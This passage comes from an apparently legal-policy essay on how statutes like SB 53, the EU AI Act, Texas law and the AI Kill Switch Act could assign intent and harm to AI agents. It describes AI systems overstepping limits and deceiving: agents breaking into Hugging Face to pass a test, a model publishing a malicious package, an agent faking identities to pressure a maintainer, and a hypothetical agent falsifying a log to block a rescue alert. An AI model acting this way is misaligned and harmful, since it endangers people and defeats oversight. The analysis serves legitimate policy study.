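The table compares the verdicts on all three warehouse cases.

| Result | Mental state if a human did it | Ashton | Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) No rescuers come | Purpose | Intended, as a means | Intended |
| (a) The worker dies | Knowledge or recklessness | Obliquely intended if almost certain | Not intended, if the model separates death from the lack of rescue |
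| (b) The faster line injures workers | Knowledge or recklessness | Obliquely intended if almost certain | Not intended |
| (c) The forklift hits a cleaner | Negligence at most | Not intended | Not intended |

The accounts differ on side effects. As Ashton points out, even the insurance bomber does not intend the passengers' deaths under the counterfactual test. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner handle side effects with a separate measure, the degree of blameworthiness. It is the amount by which an action raised the probability of an outcome compared with the best alternative, reduced if that alternative would have been much worse for the agent. If blocking the alert raises the worker's chance of dying from 10% to 90%, and passing it on would not have been significantly worse for the agent, the agent's blameworthiness for the death is 0.8, whatever it intended. A statute that adopted the intention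 test without the blameworthiness measure would allow some of the worst conduct it was meant to stop.

### Should the law look for intent in machines?

All of this assumes that it makes sense to attribute beliefs and aims to software. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, think that it mostly doesn't make sense, and that the law doesn't need to do it. They treat AI programs as agents that lack intentions but create risks for other people, so they would ask whether the people who design and use the programs took reasonable care. Where a human would be liable only for acting recklessly, knowingly or purposely, they would hold the companies behind an AI program to a standard of reasonableness. Where the law still requires an intention, they think it should presume that the program intended the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its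 actions.

Ayres and Balkin's best argument is that the law requires proof of a person's mental state mainly to protect human liberty. In *Counterman v. Colorado*, for example, the U.S. Supreme Court held that to convict someone of making online threats, the state must show that he was at least reckless, meaning that he was aware others could take his words as threats and sent them anyway. A looser rule would frighten people out of lawful speech. A program has no liberty to protect and can't be frightened into silence, they argue, so its victims shouldn't have to prove a mental state. Otherwise, a company could escape liability by replacing an employee with an AI agent.

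English law once applied a presumption similar to theirs to people. In 1960 the House of Lords held that a defendant intended the natural consequences of his act if a reasonable person would have foreseen them. The rule did not last long, because it blurred the line between murder and manslaughter. Ayres and Balkin could answer that the rule was unfair to human defendants and that a program cannot be treated unfairly in this way. But in the warehouse cases, the agent would have "intended" the lack of rescuers, the worker's death and the injuries on the faster line, because all were foreseeable, and perhaps the cleaner's injury as well. That may not matter for deciding who pays compensation, but it matters to an engineer or inspector who wants to know whether an agent sacrifices people to reach its goal or fails to notice them, because the two problems need different repairs.

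Some wrongs are also defined largely by intent. Spoofing, for example, is a form of market manipulation in which a trader tries to mislead others by placing orders they intend to cancel. An honest trading program also cancels many orders, and this is foreseeable, so a presumption about foreseeable consequences can't distinguish it from a spoofing program. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality*, argue that such laws can't be enforced against an algorithm if courts refuse to identify intent in it. They count deception as the largest group of these wrongs, and several of the July 2026 incidents involved deception.

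#### Intent inferred from behaviour

Others reply that the law has never needed to find a mind to establish intent. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) describes legal intent as a tool for allocating responsibility, which courts infer from conduct or simply impute. In 1954, a Virginia court made a man sell his farm although he said he had signed the contract as a joke, because his words and actions had reasonably conveyed that he was serious. Courts also convict companies of crimes, though companies have no minds. Courts cannot see directly into a human mind either, and an English judge once told a jury that "you cannot take the top of a man's head off" and look.

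On this view, an agent has functional intent if it selects and adjusts its actions to reach an outcome. Gervais and Nay would then attribute the conduct to the people or companies behind the agent, without giving the agent rights or legal personhood. Ayres and Balkin also want humans held liable, so the two proposals differ less in practice than their titles suggest. The main difference is whether a court should examine how the system came to choose a harmful act or apply a general presumption.

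In *Operational Agency*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) propose that a court look at how the system pursues goals as a stand-in for intent, what it predicts as a stand-in for foresight, and its safety design as a stand-in for the care its makers took. In the warehouse, the court might ask whether the agent kept blocking the alert when the sensor sent it again, whether it had forecast what would happen to the worker, and whether anyone had made rescue alerts impossible to block. The last question is about the company, and Mukherjee and Chang want the inquiry to end there. They worry about cases in which a user gives an agent a harmless instruction, such as writing a market report, and the agent launches other agents that copy protected material on a vast scale. The software cannot be a defendant, and the user can say he never asked for any copying.

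Chiappetta and Mahari (2026), in *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, want to measure functional intentionality before anything goes wrong. Evaluators would score a system from 0 to 4 on purpose, foresight, volition (starting actions unprompted), commitment over time and coherence, then take the average. A warehouse agent with a 4 for purpose and 3 for everything else would score 3.2, which puts it at level 3 on a scale from 0 to 4. Oversight would increase with the level, and a developer could lower the score by cutting back the agent's memory or planning. Chiappetta and Mahari say nobody has validated the test yet, and that a system might behave differently while being evaluated. The score would also be of limited use in court because it describes what a system can do, so the agent could have the same score whether it blocked the alert, sped up the line or hit the cleaner.

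The comparison with companies is the most disputable part of this approach. Ashton objects that a company is made up of people who do have intentions, so a court that convicts it is usually relying on somebody's state of mind. When the warehouse agent blocks the alert, there is no such person. The reply is that courts have sometimes convicted companies by adding together what various employees knew. That is a precedent for treating intent as something a court can construct, though those courts still constructed it from human knowledge.

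A court that needs to find a human state of mind behind a program's actions can look to the programmer's. In the Singapore case *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), two parties' programs had traded cryptocurrency at about 250 times the going rate, and the outcome depended on whether one side had known that the other was making a mistake. The software always did the same thing with the same inputs, so the Court of Appeal looked to what the programmer knew when he wrote it, about nine months before the trades. That works when a person chose the rule that caused the damage, but no programmer wrote a rule telling OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face.

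#### Agents that never plan

Ashton and Franklin argue that an agent can have intentions without looking ahead, though both the formal definitions and the functional approach seem to require it to. Their example is model-free reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which action works best in each situation. Once training ends, the program looks up the action it learned, without using a model of the world or making predictions.

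They compare this to human habit. A driver who brakes at a red light does so intentionally, even if she doesn't deliberate. They also borrow a test from the philosopher R. A. Duff, under which an agent intends those effects whose absence would make its action a failure. Suppose the warehouse agent had learned in training that dropping certain alerts led to higher rewards. If it dropped one and rescuers came anyway, the action would have failed by the standard of those rewards, but it would not have failed if the worker had recovered without help. So even without planning, the agent intended that nobody should come and did not intend the death, which matches the result of the counterfactual test.

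An agent that predicts nothing can hardly believe that its action will have an effect, and Ashton and Franklin concede that they may be stretching the idea of belief. They propose judging the agent together with the environment that trained it, because the connection between the action and its results was formed there. But then much of the "intention" seems to belong to the training process and the people who designed it. It is also hard to see where to draw the line, since by Duff's test alone a mousetrap might intend to catch mice.

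Today's agents write out plans, so courts will rarely face one that only reacts. The argument still matters for these agents because training can give them tendencies they never write down. OpenAI traced a habit of searching for hidden files to a training run. If that habit contributed to the attack on Hugging Face, part of the explanation is in the training records rather than in anything the agents wrote in July.

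### The Hugging Face attack under the definitions

The agents in that attack wanted to pass a test, and they broke into Hugging Face to get information they thought would help. Under Ashton's definitions, they directly intended the break-in. They could have given up on the tasks, they expected their actions to get them into the company's systems, and getting in was a necessary step in their plan. The break-in was a means to their goal whether they mainly wanted details of the scoring or solutions to the tasks. The plan was pointless, but that doesn't change whether they intended the break-in. English law applies the same rule to people, so someone who tries to kill a man who is already dead can still be guilty of attempted murder.

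The harm to Hugging Face, such as exposed data and days of repair work, was a side effect. The agents gained nothing from it, so under the counterfactual test it would count as unintended. But their messages suggest that they were aware of the harm and recognised the attack as unethical. If a human team had left that record, a prosecutor would have a strong case that it broke in on purpose and was at least reckless about the damage.

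Whether Anthropic's Mythos 5 acted deliberately is harder to judge. It published its malicious package after concluding that the internet around it was simulated, and someone who sincerely believes that nothing is real doesn't intend real damage. But it had also written that publishing would be wrong if the internet were real, so it was aware of the risk. Publishing anyway is close to what the Model Penal Code calls recklessness, which involves consciously disregarding a risk, and Anthropic eventually used the same word.

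The definitions of intent don't address how to judge many agents acting together. About 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, and it would probably have gone ahead even if any one of them had dropped out. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner discuss a similar case, in which many fishermen each catch too much and the fish stock collapses. Each fisherman's blameworthiness is low, because his restraint would hardly have changed the outcome, but the group's is close to 1, the maximum. They suggest judging people both as individuals and as members of a group, and say that the question needs more research. For software, judging the group as a whole seems natural, since one company launched all the agents and could have stopped them.

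### Evidence that could settle a claim of intent

Investigators can often replay an AI agent's situation with one detail changed to see whether it would still act the same way, which is impossible with a human suspect. They can therefore run the counterfactual test as well as calculate its result. For the blocked alert, two replays would distinguish between three explanations.

| Change in the replay | Agent wanted the line to keep running | Agent has a fixed habit of dropping such alerts | Agent wanted the worker hurt |
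|---|---|---|---|
| Rescuers no longer need to stop the line | Passes the alert on | Blocks it | Blocks it |
| The worker is unhurt, but helping him would stop the line | Blocks it | Blocks it | Passes it on |

Investigators would have to run each replay many times, because a model can act differently on identical inputs. Anthropic did something similar with the Mythos 5 case, and the results led the company to abandon its first, more charitable explanation. However, a model may behave better in a replay than it did in the original incident if it detects signs of a test.

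The agent's written reasoning is also evidence, much as a suspect's emails are in court. If the warehouse agent wrote "rescue would stop the line" before it blocked the alert, it had at least represented that connection, and the company could hardly claim otherwise. An innocent explanation in the reasoning is weaker evidence. Mythos 5 wrote that its surroundings were simulated, but the replays suggest that its drive to finish the task partly produced this belief. If the reasoning doesn't mention a motive, that proves very little, since a model need not write down everything that influences it.

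Finally, investigators can look inside the model. Ashton expected this to be a great advantage over human trials, because anyone with access to an algorithm could check what it had foreseen. That is true of a program that stores its forecasts in a table, but a language model has billions of unlabeled numbers, and Rane (2024), in *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI*, notes that intent is difficult to define in terms of them. She concludes that courts will ask how a reasonable person would interpret an AI system's words and actions, as a Canadian tribunal did when it held an airline responsible for false information from its chatbot.

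Researchers can more easily answer the narrower question of whether a network's internal activity carries a particular piece of information, such as the presence of a person in an aisle. If the forklift's network carried that information when the forklift set off, the cleaner was not an unseen worker, and the case starts to look like recklessness. To show that the information affected the decision, researchers would also have to alter that activity and see whether the forklift's route changed.

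The public evidence in the Hugging Face case is mostly what the agents wrote and did. METR could not run the main model, so it could not test whether the agents would have left Hugging Face alone if they had known that nobody was checking how they got their answers. OpenAI has the model and could test this.

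## How laws and bills word the test

Replaying an incident requires access to the model and a lot of time, and companies need to know the rule before anything goes wrong. Legislators have therefore mostly looked for wording that doesn't require establishing what a machine intended. Some laws refer to the intent of the people behind the system. Others refer to the system's objective or effect, to the crime a human would have committed by doing the same thing, or to a list of suspicious behaviours.

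### The developer's aim

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in the Texas Legislature's *Business and Commerce Code* (2025), bars anyone from developing or deploying an AI system "in a manner that intentionally aims to incite or encourage a person" to hurt themselves, hurt somebody else or commit a crime. The intent must belong to a person or a company, because only they develop or deploy AI systems. An investigator would look for evidence of it in design documents, instructions to engineers and internal messages, as in any other case about corporate intent.

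A clause in an earlier draft before the Texas Legislature provided that an AI system itself "shall not intentionally use" deceptive trade practices, which would have required a court to find intent in software. The enacted chapter has no such clause.

Some of the other Texas prohibitions are even narrower. One applies only to a person who builds or deploys a system with the "sole intent" of impairing someone's constitutional rights, and almost any commercial product has some other purpose, such as making a profit. Another bans systems intended to discriminate unlawfully, but a worse outcome for a protected group does not by itself prove that intent. Ferraro and Saber (2025), in *Texas Just Created A New Model for State AI Regulation*, describe the act as prohibiting "only a few intentional harms".

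### Objective or effect

Article 5 of the EU AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans certain kinds of manipulation whether or not anyone intended harm. It covers AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques with "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour. The technique must impair a person's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. That decision must cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to someone. Another clause covers systems that exploit people's age, disability, or social or economic situation.

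Suppose a lender trains a sales chatbot by rewarding it for every signed contract, and the chatbot learns to tell anxious customers that an offer ends in ten minutes when it doesn't. If the false deadline pushes people into ruinous loans, that effect could be enough to break the law, even though nobody at the lender wrote the line or wanted it. One of the act's recitals, the explanatory passages before its articles, confirms that the provider or deployer need not have intended significant harm.

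The European Commission's non-binding guidelines on prohibited practices extend the ban on "purposefully" manipulative techniques to systems that pick up such techniques during training, for example because people gave higher ratings to manipulative answers. On this reading, "purposefully" describes what the technique is for, and nobody has to prove that an engineer chose it. However, the recital excludes distortions that come from outside the system when the provider or deployer could not control or reasonably foresee them.

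### A crime if a human had done it

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) based one part of its definition of "critical harm" on a comparison with human crime. That part applied when a model acted with limited human oversight and caused death, great bodily injury, or property damage or loss, and the same conduct by a human would be a Penal Code crime "that requires intent, recklessness, or gross negligence". Soliciting or aiding such a crime also counted. With this wording, the drafters did not have to list offences. The definition included murder, fraud, arson, kidnapping and manslaughter, but excluded offences that require only ordinary carelessness or no fault.

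Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected mainly to its focus on the largest and most expensive models. He argued that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, and that the bill would apply strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system. He did not mention the crime clause, so the veto is not evidence that its wording was unworkable.

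Exactly a year later Newsom signed the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which names the crimes instead. One part of its definition of catastrophic risk covers a model that acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". The conduct must either be a cyberattack or amount to murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it.

Replacing the formula with a list of crimes leaves gaps. If an unsupervised model running a chemical plant wrecked it without killing anybody, the human equivalent would probably be arson or vandalism, and neither is on the list. The incident would then count only if it fit another branch of the definition, such as the one for a model "evading the control" of its developer or user. A cyberattack counts without any comparison to a human crime, but the act does not define "cyberattack."

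New York made the same change. According to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, the 2025 version of the RAISE Act applied SB 1047's formula to New York crimes. The formula fit poorly because "gross negligence" is not one of the standard categories in New York's penal law, which are intention, knowledge, recklessness and criminal negligence. The New York State Legislature's *A. 9449* replaces that text with California's newer clause, word for word.

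| Text | Human involvement | Conduct that counts |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Limited oversight | Any Penal Code crime that requires intent, recklessness or gross negligence |
| RAISE Act, 2025 version (replaced) | No meaningful intervention | The same formula, applied to New York's penal law |
| SB 53 (in force) | No meaningful oversight, intervention or supervision | Cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft |
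| RAISE Act, amended version (from January 2027) | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 |

### Listed behaviours

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) mostly describes what a dangerous system does. Its emergency powers depend on a "covered incident", which includes a system that:

- sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down;
- conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
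- pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

The bill's examples of the unintended goal are a system defying instructions in a high-stakes setting, changing safety restrictions without permission, subverting a monitor, or getting access to its own weights. A separate entry covers conduct the developer or operator did not intend if it causes enough deaths or economic damage, whatever the system was trying to do.

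Lists like this are attractive because engineers can check many of the items in ordinary records. If the records show that an agent disabled a shutdown command and kept running, engineers can tell without a theory of machine minds that something on the list has happened.

SB 53 uses the same technique for incident reports. A developer must report a model that uses deceptive techniques against the developer to subvert controls or monitoring, if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. SB 53 exempts only evaluations "designed to elicit this behavior", whereas the Kill Switch Act exempts anything that happens in red-teaming (deliberate attempts to expose a system's flaws) or "other structured testing".

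The bill's exemption for testing might have excluded the July attack on Hugging Face, as the news agency Anadolu noted. The sponsors could argue that the attack was not red-teaming, because their definition requires a controlled environment and the agents had left theirs by reaching the internet. But the bill also exempts "other structured testing" without that condition, and a developer's lawyers would rely on it. California's exemption is harder to apply to the attack because it covers only deception that a test was designed to produce. OpenAI's test was meant to make the agents hack, so if they also deceived OpenAI's own monitoring, the test was not designed to produce that deception.

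#### The excuse that the AI acted alone

California also bars defendants in civil suits from arguing that an AI caused the alleged harm autonomously. The law, AB 316, has been in force since January 2026 and covers anyone who developed, modified or used the AI system. It partly answers Ayres and Balkin's worry that a company could escape liability by replacing an employee with an AI agent.

AB 316 does not create a new ground for liability, so a plaintiff still has to prove negligence, a defective product or some other existing ground. The defendant can still dispute causation or foreseeability, or blame another person or company. In the case of the warehouse agent whose forklift hit a cleaner, the company could still argue that the collision was unforeseeable, but not that the agent chose the route by itself.

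Under A. 9449, New York's amended act lets a large developer assert that another "person, entity, or factor" is responsible for the harm. A developer might describe the model's own unprompted choice as such a factor, a defense that AB 316 would rule out in a California civil suit.

### The warehouse cases under the four wordings

In one warehouse case, the agent blocked a rescue alert to keep the line running. In another, it sped up the line although it forecast more injuries, and in the third, it sent a forklift down an aisle without representing that a person might be there. This comparison of the wordings assumes that each case ends in one death and that no human was supervising the agent. It ignores thresholds for the size of the model, the company and the damage, although one death would be too few to meet those in SB 53 or the Kill Switch Act.

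| Case | Developer's aim (Texas) | Objective or effect (EU, Article 5) | Human-equivalent test (SB 53) | Listed behaviours (Kill Switch Act) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) The blocked alert | Not covered | Probably not covered | Covered, as murder | Covered |
| (b) The faster line | Not covered | Not covered | Doubtful | Covered, because of the death |
| (c) The unseen worker | Not covered | Not covered | Probably not covered | Arguably covered, because of the death |

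The Texas clause covers none of the cases, because nobody at the company aimed at harm and the agent did not incite or encourage anybody. Even if a manager had told the agent to block rescue alerts, the clause would not fit well, because the agent would be causing the harm itself instead of persuading a person to cause it. Other laws would apply to the manager.

Article 5 deals with techniques that influence people's decisions. Speeding up a conveyor line or misdirecting a forklift does not influence anybody's decision. The blocked alert comes closer to being covered, because the agent had to falsify a sensor log, and a supervisor reading it might have decided not to send help. But a false log entry is very different from the manipulation that the article is mainly about. A legislature could apply the phrase "objective or effect" to killing in general, which would cover all three cases because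 a death was an effect of each.

The results of SB 53's test depend on California criminal law, under which murder requires malice. Malice can consist of knowingly endangering life with conscious disregard for it. A manager who blocked a rescue alert for an injured worker would probably meet that standard.

The manager who sped up the line is a harder case. If he accepted a small extra risk of injury on each shift, a prosecutor would more likely consider manslaughter than murder, and SB 53 does not list manslaughter. SB 1047 could have covered him if his conduct was grossly negligent. A driver who had no idea anyone was in the aisle would have committed none of the crimes SB 53 lists.

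The Kill Switch Act covers the blocked alert because the agent's unintended conduct caused a death. It also covers the agent's concealment of its action, if the sensor log counts as a monitoring mechanism. In the case of the faster line, the agent hid nothing and pursued the goal it was given, so only the entry for deadly unintended conduct applies. That entry would not apply if the company had approved the higher speed. It might also cover the forklift, though the company could object that it intended forklifts to use that aisle and that only the collision was unintended.

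### What each wording misses

The Texas wording addresses companies that set out to build a harmful system, which are unusual. None of the July 2026 incidents involved one. Intent is also hard to prove when the best evidence comes from the company under investigation. The attorney general can demand a high-level description of a system's purpose and intended use, but the company chooses how to word it. The attorney general may also ask for other documents reasonably necessary to the investigation, so an email that reveals intent could still settle a case.

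A rule based on intent can also discourage companies from finding out what their systems do. Texas reduces that problem by protecting defendants who discover a violation through their own testing. The narrow wording also helps small businesses, which can comply without hiring an auditor as long as they don't try to make people hurt themselves or others.

The phrase "objective or effect" has nearly the opposite problem, because "effect" covers accidents as well as deliberate harm. A general ban on AI systems that have the effect of injuring people would therefore not be limited to deliberate harm. The EU avoids this by applying the phrase only to manipulation, or exploitation of vulnerable people, that involves significant harm. As a result, the article does not cover an AI agent that breaks into a server.

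Article 5 might not even cover the British test in which an agent invented several identities to press a software maintainer into approving malicious code. Suppose a company had released that agent in the EU. The agent's technique was deceptive and its objective was clear, but Article 5 seems to require that the person make a decision they would not otherwise have made, and the maintainer refused to approve the code.

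A list of behaviours can only include what drafters have thought of, and the Kill Switch Act's phrase about unintended goals does a poor job of covering the rest. The warehouse agent blocked the alert to keep deliveries on time, which was the goal the company intended. The problem was how the agent pursued that goal, which the phrase doesn't address. The phrase is also too broad. If a bank's customer-service agent helps a customer's daughter with her homework, it is pursuing a goal the bank never intended, which on a literal reading is a "loss-of-control scenario". The bill would require any government order to be proportionate, so nobody would shut the agent down over homework, but the bank might still have to file a report.

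The listed behaviours also partly depend on intent. "Sabotage", "concealment" and "subverting" all imply a purpose, and the bill refers to a technology's "intention". The drafters partly solved this for shutdown by adding "interference", which can cover a software crash as well as deliberate resistance. They added no such word for concealment, so if an agent's action is missing from a log, investigators have to find out whether the agent removed the entry or the logging software failed.

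### Does the human-equivalent test bring the mental state back?

The mental state matters because it is part of the crime. Suppose an AI agent moves a client's money into the wrong account. If it misread the account number, a human who did the same would have made a mistake, but if it took the money to pay for computing time it needed for its task, a human who did the same could be guilty of theft, even though the transfer may look identical. Similarly, killing somebody is not murder without malice, and extortion involves using force or fear to get something.

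Anyone applying the test therefore has to decide what the imaginary human knew and wanted. SB 53 does not specify this, and the choice can reverse the result. The forklift case has at least three possibilities.

- Outward conduct alone: a vehicle hit a person and killed her. This does not settle whether the human equivalent is murder, manslaughter or no crime at all.
- An ordinary person in the system's place: a driver at the wheel would have seen the cleaner. If he kept going, he might be guilty of murder, so a blind spot in the software would turn an accident into one of the gravest crimes.
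- A person with the system's own information and reasons: the driver did not know that anyone was there, so he committed none of the listed crimes.

The test gives the most sensible results when the imaginary human has the system's information and reasons. This reading also makes the blocked alert look like murder, because the agent had information about the injured worker and stopped the call for help to keep the line moving. But someone then has to establish what information the agent was using and what it was trying to achieve. That is an inquiry into functional intent, and it has all the difficulties of replays and unreliable written reasoning.

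The problem is smaller in SB 53 than it would be in a criminal code, because the clause is part of a definition of risk that developers use mainly to plan ahead. A developer can test whether its model will take money by deceit, and prepare for that, without proving that any particular transfer was theft.

The definition becomes harder to apply after an incident. The developer has 15 days to report harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, but it might claim that it need not report because the agent lacked malice. The act partly covers this case by also requiring reports of any "loss of control" that causes death or bodily injury, whether or not the same conduct by a human would be a crime. However, it does not define "loss of control". If a legislature put the human-equivalent clause into a ban or a rule on compensation, disputes about the agent's state of mind could decide who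 wins.

The cyberattack branch avoids the dispute by naming the act itself. The difference would matter for Anthropic's Mythos 5, which attacked real systems after concluding that they were simulated. A human thief who sincerely believed the money was fake would have a serious defence to a theft charge, and a developer could try to use the same defence under the human-equivalent test. Under the cyberattack branch, the developer would have to make the much harder argument that a real break-in was not a cyberattack because the model had concluded that the systems were simulated.

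## What counts as harm

An AI agent that breaks into a server, copies some files and leaves everything running has carried out a cyberattack, but people can disagree about whether it harmed anyone. Most of the laws and bills avoid this question by naming crimes or counting deaths, but a general ban on AI systems harming people would have to define harm.

### A rule against all harm

The best-known ban on robots harming people comes from a 1942 science fiction story by Isaac Asimov, whose first law of robotics forbids a robot to injure a human being or to let one come to harm by doing nothing. Four ordinary cases show why a legislature could not enact this law.

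- Surgery: a robot that removes an inflamed appendix has to cut the patient open. If it refuses, the appendix may burst.
- A truthful diagnosis: a medical chatbot tells a man that his cancer is incurable, and he is devastated. A comforting lie would cost him the chance to put his affairs in order.
- A refusal to help: a man asks an assistant how to open a locked car because, he says, a child is trapped inside in the heat. If the story is true and the assistant refuses, it lets the child come to harm. If it helps everyone who tells the story, it will also help thieves.
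- Two injuries: a self-driving car can hit a stopped vehicle or a safety fence, and either will hurt the driver.

Asimov's law doesn't allow one harm to be weighed against another, so these systems can break it whatever they do. The part about inaction is also ambiguous. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, ask whether similar words in a later version of the law refer to causing harm by inaction or just to failing to benefit people. An assistant with millions of users could always have done more for some of them, so if the law covers failing to benefit people, its developer would break it every day.

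### Worse off than otherwise

The most widely accepted definition among philosophers is the counterfactual comparative account, under which an action harms a person if she would have been better off, on balance, without it. By this definition, the appendix operation harms nobody, and the honest diagnosis harms the man only if his life would have gone better without the news.

Richens and colleagues turn the comparison into a number. They choose a default action, such as giving no treatment, and estimate how the same person would have fared under it. If *U* is how good an outcome is for that person, then

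harm = max(0, *U* under the default action − *U* as things turned out),

averaged over whatever remains uncertain. Because the result can't fall below zero, a benefit to one patient never cancels an injury to another.

Their main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the other 40%, half of whom die. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. With either treatment, 80 in 100 patients survive, so a system that looked only at survival could not choose between them. Doctors prefer Treatment 1 because it kills no one, whereas ten of the 20 patients killed by Treatment 2 would have recovered untreated.

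*Quantifying Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) gets different numbers from the same facts because it compares each treatment with every available option, not only with no treatment. Treatment 2 would have cured 80% of the 20 patients who die after Treatment 1, so the paper counts 16 of them as harmed by Treatment 1. It also counts all 20 people whom Treatment 2 kills as harmed, including those the disease would have killed anyway.

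| Out of 100 patients | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who survive | 80 | 80 |
| Patients the treatment harms, according to Richens and colleagues | 0 | 10 |
| Patients the treatment harms, according to Beckers and colleagues | 16 | 20 |

Both definitions rank Treatment 1 as less harmful. But if the law fined developers for each patient their AI system harmed, the developer of a system that prescribed Treatment 1 would owe no fines under one definition and 16 fines per 100 patients under the other.

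A law could also require a system to avoid needless harm rather than all harm. Richens and colleagues model this by subtracting a penalty for expected harm from the value of each action. If the penalty gives harm the same weight as survival, Treatment 1 scores 0.8 and Treatment 2 scores 0.7. They also applied the method to a statistical model of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole, where a dose somewhat below the most effective one reduced harm by 90% and benefit by only 2%. A duty of reasonable care could fault a system that always chose the most effective dose, because it would cause a lot of harm for very little gain.

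Richens and colleagues prove that penalising bad outcomes in training can't always produce the same restraint. For any training objective that scores only actions and their outcomes, some change in conditions would lead the system to choose a needlessly harmful action. The proof doesn't show how likely such a change is.

### Baselines, omissions and harm that would have happened anyway

Whether an act counts as harm depends on what the outcome is compared with. If Alice decides not to give Bob a set of golf clubs, he is worse off than he might have been, but few people would say she harmed him. If Alice is a shop clerk and Bob has already paid for the clubs, withholding them does harm him, because he was entitled to expect them.

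Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, count an outcome as harm only if it is worse than a default. They give no general rule for choosing the default and see that flexibility as an advantage. In one of their cases, a hospital uses an AI system that finds brain tumours more accurately than doctors do. The system misses a tumour that a doctor would probably have caught, and the patient dies. Studying the scan can't settle the dispute that follows, because the family and the hospital disagree about the default. The family compares his death with what a doctor would have done. The hospital replies that using the system was the best policy overall, and that the only fair comparison is with other outcomes under that policy.

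Omissions raise the same problem. In the warehouse, the agent that blocked the rescue alert made the injured worker worse off than he would have been, because help was already on its way. If an agent instead saw a worker collapse on camera and could have called an ambulance but didn't, whether it harmed him would depend on whether watching for injuries was part of its job. People generally have no legal duty to rescue strangers, but an employer has duties to its workers, and a legislature would have to decide which rule applies to the employer's software.

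Sometimes the harm would have happened anyway. If Alice steals Bob's clubs a moment before Eve would have stolen them, he is no worse off than he would have been without Alice, so the simple comparison implies that she didn't harm him. The same reasoning could excuse each agent in the attack on Hugging Face. Richens and colleagues instead hold Eve's behaviour fixed. She did not in fact rob Bob, so without Alice's theft he would still have his clubs. Beckers and colleagues also conclude that Alice harmed Bob, using a more general definition of causation.

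Their version of the self-driving car example shows that the verdict can depend on which options are counted. The car will hit a stopped vehicle in eight seconds, and its driver, Bob, would need ten seconds to take over. The car steers into the fence and injures him. For Bob, no injury is worth 1, the fence injury 0.5 and the collision 0. If the default is no injury, the car harmed Bob. But it did not "strictly" harm him, because that narrower category excludes cases in which the alternative, here the collision, would have been even worse. Bob says he could have swerved around the obstacle if the car had alerted him. If he is right, and alerting him counts as an option, the car strictly harmed him. A manufacturer could therefore improve its legal position by building a car with fewer options, unless the law also takes into account which options it should have built in.

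Statutes usually deal with these problems through their wording on causation. Under SB 53, a model need only "materially contribute" to deaths or damage, so it need not be the decisive cause. New York's RAISE Act, as first proposed, was narrower and required the harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. SB 53 also excludes risks from publicly accessible information, as Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) notes. That exclusion sets a baseline for harm, since a model that repeats what anyone could look up arguably leaves nobody worse off.

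### Kinds of harm

In Homeland Security Newswire's *How Should AI Be Regulated?*, a legal scholar proposes starting from the interests that the law should protect, whatever the technology. The scholar lists privacy, autonomy, equality and safety, and counts physical, psychological and security harms under safety. This approach covers both the attack on Hugging Face and a teenager's suicide after heavy chatbot use, which existing rules treat as unrelated problems. It also covers biased hiring software and careless handling of personal data, so it is much broader than a law against deliberate harm. There are six main candidates for what would count as harm under that narrower law.

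| Kind of harm | Existing or proposed coverage | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Death and physical injury | SB 53, Kill Switch Act | Working out what would have happened otherwise |
| Psychological harm | EU ban on manipulation, if the harm is significant; companion-chatbot rules | Honest bad news is also distressing |
| Manipulation | EU ban on manipulation | People who resist may lose nothing |
| Extortion | SB 53's list of crimes | The threat does damage even if the victim never gives in |
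| Financial loss | SB 53 and Kill Switch Act, for very large losses | Fair competition also costs people money |
| Damage to computer systems | SB 53's cyberattack clause | Copying data may break nothing |

Death and injury are the easiest harms to justify including. Whether financial loss should count depends on how it was caused. A pricing agent that undercuts a rival shop may cost the shop's owner more than a thief would, but only the theft is unlawful.

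For manipulation, extortion and break-ins, banning the conduct makes more sense than measuring the damage. The software maintainer who refused the malicious code in the British government's test lost some time, which would be a very small harm under the counterfactual definition. Criminal law handles such cases by punishing attempts, and AI law could do the same. Break-ins also create danger that an immediate count of losses would miss. Someone can use a stolen password months later, and a hospital that can't trust its records may have to delay treatment.

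Psychological harm needs the most careful wording. A ban on causing distress would cover giving someone an honest but upsetting diagnosis, so the safest choice for developers would be to build chatbots that avoid bad news. Legislators can reduce that risk by requiring both serious harm and a wrongful method, such as deception or pressure, as the EU does.

### How much harm is enough

SB 53 and the Illinois law share the FRONTIER Act's threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident. Anthropic's draft bill uses the same figures to limit when a judge could halt a model. The risk would also have to be foreseeable and near-term and, Baker Botts notes, come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. Under the Kill Switch Act, ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage would be enough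 for emergency powers if the company did not intend the conduct, Anadolu reports.

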